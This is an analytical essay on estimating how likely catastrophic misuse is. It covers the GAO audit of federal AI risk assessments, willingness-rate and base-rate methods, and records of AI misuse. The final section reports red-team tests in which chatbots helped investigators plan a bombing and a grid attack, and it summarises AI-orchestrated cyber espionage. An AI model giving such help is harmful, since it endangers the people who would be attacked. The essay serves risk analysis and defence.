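An agency can list threats, describe the damage each could do and suggest remedies without a good estimate of how often people will attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objects to assessments that leave out likelihood. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO reviewed 17 assessments of AI risk and found that none had measured both the size of a harm and its probability.

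### The audit of 17 assessments

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure (the systems a country cannot do without, such as water, electricity and food supplies) to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The agencies had to send their first assessments to DHS by 29 January 2024 and new ones every year after that. Nine agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and the Treasury, submitted 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections.

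The assessments covered more than misuse. CISA's guidance grouped the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and faults in how people design or install those systems. Only attacks that use AI count as misuse, and many would be far too small to be catastrophes. The audit therefore doesn't show how likely catastrophic misuse is, but the auditors' complaint applies to any list of threats.

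The auditors chose six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk and checked the selection with experts, including DHS. They then rated how fully each assessment had carried out each activity.

| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
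| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

According to GAO's totals for each sector, fourteen assessments fully completed three of the six, and the other three assessments fully completed two.

To fully identify potential risks, an agency had to give the threats, the vulnerabilities, the likelihood of occurrence and the level of impact. Most assessments covered everything except likelihood, which only one included. That one still received only partial credit, so it must have left out something else. GAO gave no agency credit for the level of risk, which combines likelihood with impact, although most had described the impact.

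Sixteen assessments proposed ways to reduce risk, such as testing AI systems, installing backups and adding kill switches, but none fully matched the measures to the risks. The audit's summary says this was because nobody had evaluated the level of risk. Its main text calls the missing evaluation only "a contributing factor", which seems more accurate, because to pass, an agency only had to record which risks each measure was meant to address, and that takes no probabilities. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name the strategies. Another listed measures against AI-assisted attacks but did not connect them to particular risks. Both agencies could have fixed these faults without estimating likelihoods, though they would have needed likelihoods to decide which measures to fund first.

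### What GAO means by likelihood

GAO defines the likelihood of occurrence as "the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability". This describes an attacker's ability to exploit a weakness, not the probability that anyone will try. It is closer to vulnerability than to threat in the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula.

The audit defines the level of risk differently, as a measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The probability of a deliberate attack depends on whether someone attempts one. Suppose a foreign intelligence service would have a 90% chance of disabling a water plant if it tried, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in any given year. The attack's likelihood is about 90% under the first definition, but the yearly probability of a successful attack is 0.09%. An agency that combined the 90% with the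 damage would overstate the yearly risk about a thousandfold.

NIST SP 800-30, one of the guides GAO drew on for its six activities, avoids the confusion by having analysts rate attempts and their effects separately. An agency that followed only GAO's definition could report a likelihood for every threat without rating attempts.

### Why the agencies gave no likelihoods

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on the risks. David Hinchman, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that agencies were "just starting to keep those records".

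The agencies also blamed their instructions. Most had followed a template that DHS issued in November 2023, which had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the ways to reduce them. The template did not cover estimating likelihoods, assessing the level of risk, or matching measures to risks. No agency fully completed any of these three activities, while at least 15 of the 17 assessments fully completed each of the other three. This suggests that agencies mostly did what the template covered. But the omitted activities are also the hardest, so agencies might not have completed them in 90 days even with a better template.

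The excuse is weaker for CISA, the part of DHS that supplied the template. It was responsible for nine of the 17 assessments, including those for dams, nuclear plants and information technology, and could have added a likelihood section.

In August 2024, CISA issued a new template asking agencies to match measures to particular uses of AI and to describe risks with percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template filled most of the gaps but did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. Another DHS framework, published that November, covered the impact of AI failures and attacks, but CISA officials said it did not cover their likelihood.

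GAO made one recommendation, that DHS quickly update its guidance to fill the remaining gaps and share it with all nine agencies. DHS agreed. In a letter of 2 December 2024, it promised further guidance with "consequence and likelihood scoring" and estimated it would finish by 31 March 2025. The agencies' second round of assessments was due two months before that date, although DHS said it would discuss the new approach with them in the meantime. Because a score is not a probability, scoring might not have solved the problem either.

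### What happened after the audit

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records, days before the second round of AI assessments was due. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general, but the revocation ended their duty to report on AI every year. GAO's later account of its recommendation mentions no second round.

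GAO still lists the recommendation as open. DHS attributed the delay to a separate review of infrastructure policy, which had paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security. It did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and said agencies would then need more time to carry it out. In February 2026, DHS expected to finish the work GAO had asked for by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first said. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* cites media reports that a new framework was under consideration in early 2026.

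The order that began the review, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), also called for more quantification. In it, President Trump gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that "quantifies natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. He wanted the figures to inform federal budgets, intelligence work and private investment. The deadline passed in November 2025. Almost a year later, CISA announced a strategy that included helping the White House develop the register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

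Under the same strategy, CISA will prioritize infrastructure by consequence, concentrating on whatever would do the most damage if disrupted. It also plans to rely more on intelligence when making decisions, which could supply some of the missing information about attackers.

The register may also leave out the most extreme threats. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for quantifying risk from realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Catastrophic misuse of AI can easily sound speculative because it has no precedent. But calling a scenario unrealistic is a judgement about its likelihood. If officials exclude it without giving a probability, no one can tell whether they thought the chance was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

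### How a missing probability changes the ranking

Suppose an agency has to rank two threats. Threat A has a 2% chance of an attempt each year, a 50% chance of success if someone tries, and a loss of $1 billion if the attack succeeds. Threat B has a 0.1% chance of an attempt, a 90% chance of success and a loss of $5 billion.

| | Threat A | Threat B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attempt in a year (T) | 0.02 | 0.001 | |
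| Probability of success if attempted (V) | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Loss if successful (C) | $1 billion | $5 billion | |
| Conditional risk (V × C) | $500 million | $4.5 billion | B |
| Yearly risk (T × V × C) | $10 million | $4.5 million | A |

Leaving out the probability of an attempt makes B look nine times as serious as A, when A is more than twice as serious as B because an attempt at A is twenty times as likely. An agency that used GAO's definition of likelihood would also rank B first, because it would enter roughly 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.

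The order of the threats affects which safeguards the agency buys. Suppose it can afford one safeguard, which costs $3 million a year and would halve the chance of success for either A or B. If the agency ranks the threats by conditional risk, it will use the safeguard against B and prevent an average of $2.25 million in losses a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. The same safeguard would prevent an average of $5 million a year if used against A.

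An agency might reasonably protect against B anyway, because a $5 billion loss could overwhelm its ability to recover, and the yearly average does not reflect that. But an official who puts B first for that reason should say so. Otherwise, a reader may think B is first because it is likely.

### When a list is enough

A list can be useful without probabilities. DHS used the 17 assessments to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, which it published in April 2024. GAO itself called the assessments an important step.

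Threat lists work best when the same precautions help against most of the threats on them. In November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against government bodies and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" but did not give a number. CISA said the tools made attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but did not change their basic methods or the weaknesses they exploited. It recommended exposing fewer systems to the internet, improving detection and rehearsing the response to an attack. An operator would have reason to do these things whether it expected one attack a year or ten.

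This reasoning fails once precautions compete for money or staff. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, described that problem in Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). CISA had been telling agencies to install every software fix as quickly as they could, but was about to ask them to consider the risk from each weakness, because some fixes matter more than others. An agency cannot tell from a list of weaknesses alone which to fix first. The same difficulty arises with a safeguard that protects against one rare and terrible kind of AI misuse but does little against anything else.

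Critics of quantification also worry about false precision. The worry is justified, since DHS analysts once reported a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. It is a good reason to reject a figure like 2.137% for the chance of an attempt, but a weaker reason to give no figure at all, because an agency can show its uncertainty with a range.

Ranges can also show how far to trust a ranking. In the example, A is the larger risk whenever an attempt at A is more than nine times as likely as an attempt at B. Suppose the agency's 90% intervals are 0.7% to 6% for the probability of an attempt at A and 0.03% to 0.3% for B, so that each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the other inputs are correct, there is about an 80% chance that A is the larger risk. If the top of each interval were seventy times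 the bottom, as in Righetti's interval for a catastrophic biological attack, the chance would fall to about 67%.

At 67%, the ranking is only weak evidence for protecting against A first, and an agency might prefer to spend money on finding out more. But the decision depends on the numbers even if the assessment leaves them out. An agency that puts B first to reduce expected losses is assuming that an attempt at A is less than nine times as likely as an attempt at B. Writing that assumption down lets an intelligence analyst judge whether it is plausible.

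Secrecy cannot explain why GAO's audit found so few likelihoods, because the auditors read the assessments themselves and found likelihoods in only one. Secrecy is sometimes a good reason not to publish a likelihood. Attackers could learn from a precise figure that an agency has an informant, or which plot the defenders consider least likely. GAO accepted a similar argument when it declined to say which sectors had which gaps, because the assessments might contain sensitive information. But officials who decide what to protect can still have an estimate that the public doesn't see.

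An agency can often publish some information about likelihood without revealing its sources. The UK government's register, for example, gives likelihoods in broad bands, which reveal much less than the intelligence behind them. The case for secrecy is stronger for specific targets and methods, because even a band may help an attacker choose between two targets. A yearly probability that anyone in the world will attempt a certain kind of attack is much less useful to an attacker.

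The remaining defence is that conditional risk gives the right order when attempts at each threat are about equally likely. How close the probabilities must be depends on the gap in conditional risk. B's conditional risk is nine times A's, so B ranks above A as long as an attempt at A is less than nine times as likely as an attempt at B. A rough judgement that the two are similarly likely would be enough. If B's conditional risk were only 10% higher, a small difference in the probability of an attempt could reverse the order.

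Two threats are most plausibly similar in probability when the same people could choose either attack and neither takes much more effort or skill. This is much less plausible when one threat comes from criminals who attack every week for money and the other from a kind of group that has never attacked, and lists of AI threats often mix attackers this different. AI may also change the probabilities unevenly, for example by making fraud easy for thousands of people while giving a few specialists slightly more reason to attempt something far worse. An agency that assumes the probabilities are similar therefore has to check who the attackers are and how many of them would try.

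## Estimating how many people would try

The willingness rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate, is the share of capable people who would attempt an attack in a given year. If 100,000 people could carry out an attack and the willingness rate is 0.1 per million a year, they would make 0.01 attempts a year on average, or one a century.

The rate depends on how much someone has to do to count as willing. Righetti counts only people who would take real steps towards starting a pandemic on their own initiative, not those who would only tell a pollster that one would be a good thing or press a button to start one. He set the minimum effort at a month because the laboratory work alone would take that long. There is no list of such people, so he estimates the rate from records of comparable behaviour, what is known about extreme beliefs, and a survey. He says this rate is among the parts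 of his model with the weakest evidence.

### Why few people would try

Murder is rare, at five to eight killings per 100,000 people a year in the United States, and very few murderers want to kill thousands of strangers. Almost all the specialists Righetti interviewed thought the wish to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare, but several still considered an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

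Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and they can get it with far fewer deaths than a catastrophic attack would bring. Woo, an insurance modeller writing in the years after the September 11 attacks, argues in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* that a group that wants publicity has no reason to seek extremely lethal weapons, because mass killing could reduce its popular support. The IRA kept people afraid with occasional bombs of moderate size. An epidemic would also kill people on the attackers' own side. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

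These reasons don't apply to everyone. Some doomsday cults want the world to end, some people believe that extinction would end suffering, and a few radical environmentalists would welcome a disease that reduced the population. Someone acting alone has fewer allies to lose. Woo treats al-Qaeda as a separate case because it openly wanted mass casualties.

Difficulty also deters attackers. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots, and al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft in 2001 because of its scale and complexity. They went ahead anyway, so the lack of a precedent doesn't rule out an attack. Some attackers might choose a new method because it would shock people more.

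The arguments about motive support a low average rate, but they can't show how low, because the rate depends on a handful of unusual people. The argument from difficulty is less secure than the others. If AI made an attack much easier, a publicity-seeking group would still have no use for an epidemic, but someone who had wanted to cause one and thought it impossible might start trying.

### Rates from past violence

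Catastrophic AI misuse has no precedent, so an analyst estimating how many people would try it needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to provide a base rate. The base rate is the number of these events divided by the exposure, which is the number of people who could have caused one multiplied by the years of observation. For example, 20 million people observed over 30 years give an exposure of 600 million person-years.

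Righetti starts with a database of plots that lists 48 cases of people seeking biological weapons between 1993 and 2024, 13 of which involved something other than a toxin. He assumes that half of these 13 people had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), since at least half of those with a known education did. About 21 million people had STEM degrees, which gives 630 million person-years over 30 years. Dividing 6.5 cases by that total gives about 0.01 cases per million STEM graduates per year.

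Few of those people were trying to start an epidemic. The researcher Rose Hadshar went through cases since 1970 and judged which attackers would have tried if biology had made it feasible. She estimated about 2.5, counting Aum Shinrikyo as a strong case and six others as possible. That gives about 0.002 per million person-years. In his main text, Righetti assumes two cases in 30 years, which he writes as 2 per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But 20 million graduates over 30 years would give 600 million person-years and a rate of 0.003 per million. He keeps the higher figure partly because he expects some cases never became public.

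Hadshar's cases are also a poor match for the attack he models. Her list includes al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Aum Shinrikyo, all organisations that fall outside his definition. An organisation's decision to seek a weapon doesn't show how often individuals would make the same choice.

For his second method, Righetti looks at other kinds of rare violence. The table shows some of his counts, along with exposures and rates calculated from his figures.

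| Past events | Count | Person-years | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates seeking biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 6.5 | 630 million | 0.01 |
| Cases that Hadshar judged comparable, 1970–2024 | 2.5 | 1.1 billion | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 14 billion | 0.002 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 158 | 11 billion | 0.015 |
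| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 18 million | 0.3 |

He thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than any of the other kinds of violence. But he also suspects that the records miss many plots, and ends up assuming that such attempts are about as common as recorded plots against presidents.

His main text gives the rate of those plots as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. This looks like a mistake, because his appendix gives 400 million as the number of person-years per plot. The appendix figure fits the size of the population, since an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years comes to about 14 billion person-years, or roughly 400 million for each of the 32 plots. The main text therefore overstates the rate about thirtyfold, and the corrected rate is close to the one from Hadshar's cases.

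### Rates from beliefs and from a survey

In his third method, Righetti estimates how many people hold beliefs that could justify causing an epidemic and how many of them would act. Pollsters rarely ask about such beliefs, so he compares the size of online communities devoted to them with the size of communities for mainstream movements, whose support pollsters do measure. He concludes that 0.05% to 0.5% of the 210 million working-age Americans hold such beliefs. He then assumes that 2% to 8% of these believers accept an extremist version, but allows for a share up to four times as high because the beliefs are already extreme.

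He estimates how many extremists act by looking at better-documented movements. In a typical year, about one in 6,000 American supporters of jihadist violence joined a foreign terrorist group, and there was about one killing for every 650,000 far-right extremists. He assumes that between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000 extremists act each year, and guesses that 10% to 50% of those would try to cause an epidemic.

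His simulation gives a median of 27,000 extremists. With the middle of each remaining range, on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is

27,000 × 1/60,000 × 0.22 ≈ 0.1 attempts a year

The median estimate is one attempt a decade in the United States, or about 0.0005 per million people. The 90% interval runs from 0.006 to 1.7 attempts a year, a factor of about 300. The mean, which is the figure to use for the expected number of attempts, is 0.46 a year. It is more than four times the median because a few of the simulated values are very high.

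Righetti expects this method to give too low a figure, since it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who want to commit violence and find a justification later. But some people in those online communities are joking, which could make the figure too high.

The fourth method was a survey that Righetti helped to run. It asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, what share of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and what share of STEM graduates would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a weapon that could cause an epidemic. The central answers were about 10 per million for the biologists and 0.1 per million for the graduates. With about 150,000 such biologists and 20 million graduates, that would mean 1.5 attempts a year by the biologists and two by the graduates. Two respondents gave answers implying a rate of one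 in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats the survey as an upper bound.

### Choosing the final rates

Righetti settles on these willingness rates, each with a 90% interval:

| Group | Rate per million a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates in laboratory biology | 0.3 | 0.03–3 |
| STEM graduates | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 |
| Others | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 |

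He chooses these numbers by judgement rather than with a formula, giving past events more weight than the survey. He sets the number higher for biologists because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to believe it would work, and because the FBI's suspect in the 2001 letter attacks was a researcher. The survey answers suggested a hundredfold gap between biologists and STEM graduates, but he uses a tenfold gap.

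In his appendix, he averages the estimates from past events and from beliefs and reaches a much lower figure: about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. That is 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the rate he uses for STEM graduates. If he lowered all three rates thirtyfold, his estimated likelihood of a successful attack would fall from about 1% a year to about 0.03%.

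The higher rates are also hard to reconcile with the record. At 0.03 per million, 20 million STEM graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years. The database suggests that six or seven graduates sought any biological agent other than a toxin in that time, and few of them wanted an epidemic. That rate is also twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, but Righetti believes that attempts to cause an epidemic are much rarer than mass shootings.

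His figures could still be right if most attempts go unrecorded, or if the few graduates capable of an attack are much more willing than the rest, since the model applies the rate only to capable people. He gives reasons to expect both, but the records alone do not support rates this high. Superforecasters who reviewed his draft preferred an even higher range for STEM graduates, with a median interval of 0.01 to 1 per million, though his figures may have influenced them.

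### Plots missing from the record

Databases leave out many plots that police stop early or that the plotters abandon, though these could still count as attempts under a one-month test. In the United States, state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have prevented, and may prefer not to publicise them.

The gap could be large for ricin, a poison. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record contains about 3% of the cases, and an analyst should multiply the recorded rate by about thirty.

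There is little reason to think that the same correction applies to the weapons database's figure of 0.01 per million, which it would raise to 0.3. The specialists may be counting people who never put in a month of work, and police may be more likely to publicise a plot to cause an epidemic than one to poison a relative. The specialists' figure is also an impression that outsiders can't check. Government agencies could produce a better estimate by counting how many of their own closed cases meet a fixed test of effort.

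### Waves and imitation

Using a base rate assumes that people's willingness to attempt an attack stays about the same, but terrorism tends to come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people with no link to a group carried out half of them. An average taken before the rise would have been less than a third of the later rate.

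Imitation is one cause. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, White (2013) cites studies of hijackings, the insurgency in Iraq and terrorism in Colombia that use self-exciting models, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. A publicised attempt to cause an epidemic could have the same effect, but wide discussion of a danger does not always make attackers more interested in it. Righetti cites research suggesting that COVID-19 did not increase al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons.

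Successful large attacks may follow a different pattern, because governments tighten security after them. Woo models this with two states. While security is relaxed, large attacks succeed at a rate U. Each success brings in strict security, during which no large attack succeeds, and security relaxes again at a rate V. The long-run frequency of successful attacks is

UV / (U + V)

If U is 0.5 a year and V is 0.25, the relaxed state lasts two years on average and the strict state four, so there is one successful attack every six years. If the government keeps security strict for twice as long, there is one every ten years.

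Imitators may therefore be making more attempts even as fewer succeed. Someone who counted only successful attacks could conclude that people had lost interest.

### When success becomes more likely

Willingness also depends on whether people expect to succeed. Righetti compares two people who are considering a weapon. One thinks it would take a year and have a 1% chance of working, while the other expects three months and a 20% chance. The second person seems much more likely to start.

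Past willingness is therefore a poor guide if AI makes an attack easier, because some people would have tried in the past if they hadn't expected to fail. Righetti suggests that future models could link the willingness rate to the chance of success. In his own model, if 10% of STEM graduates could do the laboratory work, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If their willingness also rose to one per million, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

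### What an analyst can infer from an empty record

Even if an event has never happened, the record limits how likely it can be, provided that its yearly chance has stayed the same. If that chance is p, the probability of 50 years without an event is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 6%, so 6% is the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance. Dividing three by the number of years gives roughly the same bound.

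To get a best estimate rather than an upper bound, the analyst also needs a prior, a view of which values of p were plausible before seeing the record. Laplace's rule treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. After k events in n years, it gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/52, or 1.9%, for 50 years without an event. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values close to zero and one. It gives (k + ½)/(n + 1), or about 1% for the same record.

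The two estimates differ by a factor of two only because their priors differ. Both rules also start from a 50% chance in the first year, before there is any data, which is far too high for an engineered epidemic. A reference class would be a better starting point. Suppose past violence suggests a rate of one event in 200 years, and the analyst treats this as equivalent to 100 years of observation with half an event. Adding 50 years with no event gives half an event in 150 years, or 0.33% a year.

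The record hardly helps with very unlikely events, because 50 years without an epidemic would be consistent with any estimate in Righetti's interval. If the true chance of an epidemic were 0.02% a year, the bottom of the interval, the probability of 50 years without one would be 99%. It would be 93% at his central estimate of 0.15% and 49% at the top of the interval, 1.4%.

Attempts can fail unnoticed, so 50 years without an epidemic could still include some attempts. Even if the record contained no attempts, it would give a reliable upper bound on their rate only if attempts were usually detected. If only one in ten were detected, the upper bound would be 0.6 attempts a year instead of 0.06.

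The yearly chance may also change over time. White gives the example of US presidents. No one had assassinated a president by 1864, so a forecaster relying on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from the previous 40 years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

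The formulas would not have helped much in 1864. No US president had been assassinated in the previous 75 years, so Laplace's rule would have given a 1.3% chance of an assassination each year. At that rate, the chance of three or more in the next 37 years would have been about 1%, but three presidents were assassinated in that time.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Analysts can also estimate the chance of a very large attack from data on the many smaller ones, much as seismologists do with earthquakes. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used this method on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate the chance that at least one would kill 2,749 people or more, the paper's figure for the September 11 attacks in New York.

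They looked at how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. Above ten deaths, the data fit a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

(x / 10)^(−1.4)

For x = 2,749, this is about 0.04%. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number of attacks as deadly as September 11 is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is about 32%.

This calculation treats the curve as known. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a new curve to each. They also tried two other types of curve, under which very large attacks are less likely. The central estimates ranged from 11% to 35% over the 40 years, and the data couldn't show which curve was right. With a second database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism, the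 power law gave 53%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 85%.

The estimates become less certain for attacks larger than any in the data. Under the same power law, the chance of an attack with at least 10,000 deaths, the cut-off Righetti uses, is about 6% over 40 years, or 0.16% a year. This is almost the same as his estimate of 0.15% a year for an epidemic, but the agreement is a coincidence. The power law covers every weapon and kind of attacker, and it could be badly wrong for attacks this large, since none in the data came near that size.

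The method treats the size of each attack as a random draw from a single distribution, whoever the attackers are. Woo distinguishes groups that want publicity from groups that want mass casualties, which suggests that the sizes of their attacks follow different distributions. If the two groups are different people, more small bombings by the first would not make a catastrophe by the second more likely.

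Clauset and Woodard offer some evidence for a single distribution. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. This is good evidence about attacks that kill at least ten people, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about attacks that kill thousands.

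The forecasts depend heavily on how many attacks there will be. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 at 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. They also assumed that attacks are independent and that the process behind them does not change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reported that other statisticians had raised questions about whether attacks are independent and how best to model the extremes. The method reflects past prevention efforts only indirectly, through the attacks they failed to stop, and it can't show what would happen if governments did more or less to prevent attacks.

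Because the data contain only attacks that killed someone, the method cannot be used to estimate how many people try and fail. It is also of little use for assessing biological attacks. When Clauset and Woodard separated the data by weapon, they put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 at 2.3% over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%, compared with 37% for explosives. The figure is low because people had rarely killed anyone with chemical or biological weapons by 2007. If AI led more people to try, or made their attacks deadlier, the figure would rise, but the fitted curve cannot show by how much.

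## What recorded AI misuse says about attempts

An analyst needs evidence about AI itself to tell whether people have started using it to prepare attacks, because records of past violence cannot show this. Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu framework divides this evidence into plausibility, performance and observed use. A harmful use is plausible if the system can do the task at least once. Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task compared with other tools. Observed use is what people actually do with the system.

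### From plausibility to observed use

Researchers usually test whether misuse is plausible by playing the attacker. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This shows that someone who wanted such help could have got it, but the test didn't measure how many people want it, because everyone asking was an investigator. Refusals would not have proved the chatbots safe, since testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do.

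Performance tests come closer to an attacker's point of view. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only slightly less often, so the method would probably work for someone who wanted to fake public opinion. But the researchers sent the letters themselves, so the experiment did not test whether anyone else would. For the gravest attacks, the most informative experiment would be to give a terrorist group a new model and see what the group did, but nobody could ethically run it.

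Plausibility and performance are mainly evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed. They affect the chance of an attempt only indirectly, because people are more likely to try something that works. Observed use is direct evidence of attempts, and it can correct wrong guesses about the attackers. For example, US analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but criminals used encryption to hide from the police instead.

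Recorded misuse is imperfect evidence about attempts. Attackers try to stay hidden, and those who get caught may differ from those who don't. People who ignored one model may also start using the next one.

### What developers have found

Most records of misuse come from the companies that run the models, because they can examine their users' conversations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, cyberattacks and covert influence operations. OpenAI judged that these attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. A network can have many accounts, so the two totals are not comparable, and neither is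 a count of attempts at mass killing.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a single operation in which a suspected state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used AI to carry out attacks with much less human work than usual. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker it investigated had since adopted the same approach, from state agencies to people acting alone. One attacker stole data from thousands of organisations. These were all attempts at misuse, and many succeeded, but the attackers wanted secrets or money. Their success shows that AI is useful for crime and spying, but it is weak evidence of how many people would use AI to kill.

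Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a different selection of cases, taken from Google's work for organisations that hackers have attacked, use of its Gemini model, and its own research. Google has also reported its first case of an attacker with a tool that it believes AI helped to develop for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the tool first. If so, this is a recorded attempt that failed, but nobody can say how much damage it would have done.

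The cases closest to catastrophic misuse involve weapons. Anthropic's 2026 report describes six groups or individuals who used Claude for work related to conventional weapons. One group, in northern Yemen, wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The test launch is strong evidence of serious effort, but the group already had hardware and expertise, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

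The same report includes five cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An analyst who recorded the five cases as attempted biological attacks would be counting research that might have been misused, since none of them is an established attempt.

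### Violent crimes and chatbot conversations

Police and courts often start from a crime and then look for AI use. A student accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025 had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the previous year, according to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). On the morning of the shooting, he asked it about firearms, earlier massacres and when the student union was busiest. He has pleaded not guilty. In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier closed the attacker's account because of conversations about gun violence but decided not to tell the police, although employees urged it to.

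Both shootings were real attacks, though they caused far fewer than the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's definition of a catastrophe. They show that some attackers consult chatbots, but not that chatbots led more people to attack. People committed mass shootings long before chatbots existed, and as more of the population uses chatbots, more attackers will have used them even if AI has no effect on violence.

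Other cases begin with a warning from the developer. OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Florida who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. He received eight years' probation after prosecutors charged him with stalking, making written threats and using a communications device to commit a crime, according to NV's *Американець планував вбивство своєї колишньої дівчини й описав весь план СhatGPT*. He made a serious threat, but nobody knows whether he would have carried it out. Researchers should count him in a study of violent threats, but in a study of attempted murder only if they have evidence that he had begun to act.

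Police in Brazil also arrested a man after a warning from OpenAI, this time over conversations about killing his son and attacking other people. According to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT*, he spent 54 days in custody before his release in August, and prosecutors had not charged him. His lawyer says the conversations were not serious. An analyst cannot record the case as either an attempt or a false alarm until the investigation ends.

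### Why these counts are not rates

Calculating a ban rate requires the total number of users. The 832 banned accounts would amount to about 83 bans per million users in roughly a year if there were 10 million users, and about eight per million if there were 100 million (both user numbers are invented). Even a correct number of accounts would not give the number of people. In Anthropic's biology cases, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A group that worked on military drones had nine accounts, but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. Another operator returned within days of a ban, so the same person could appear in the count twice.

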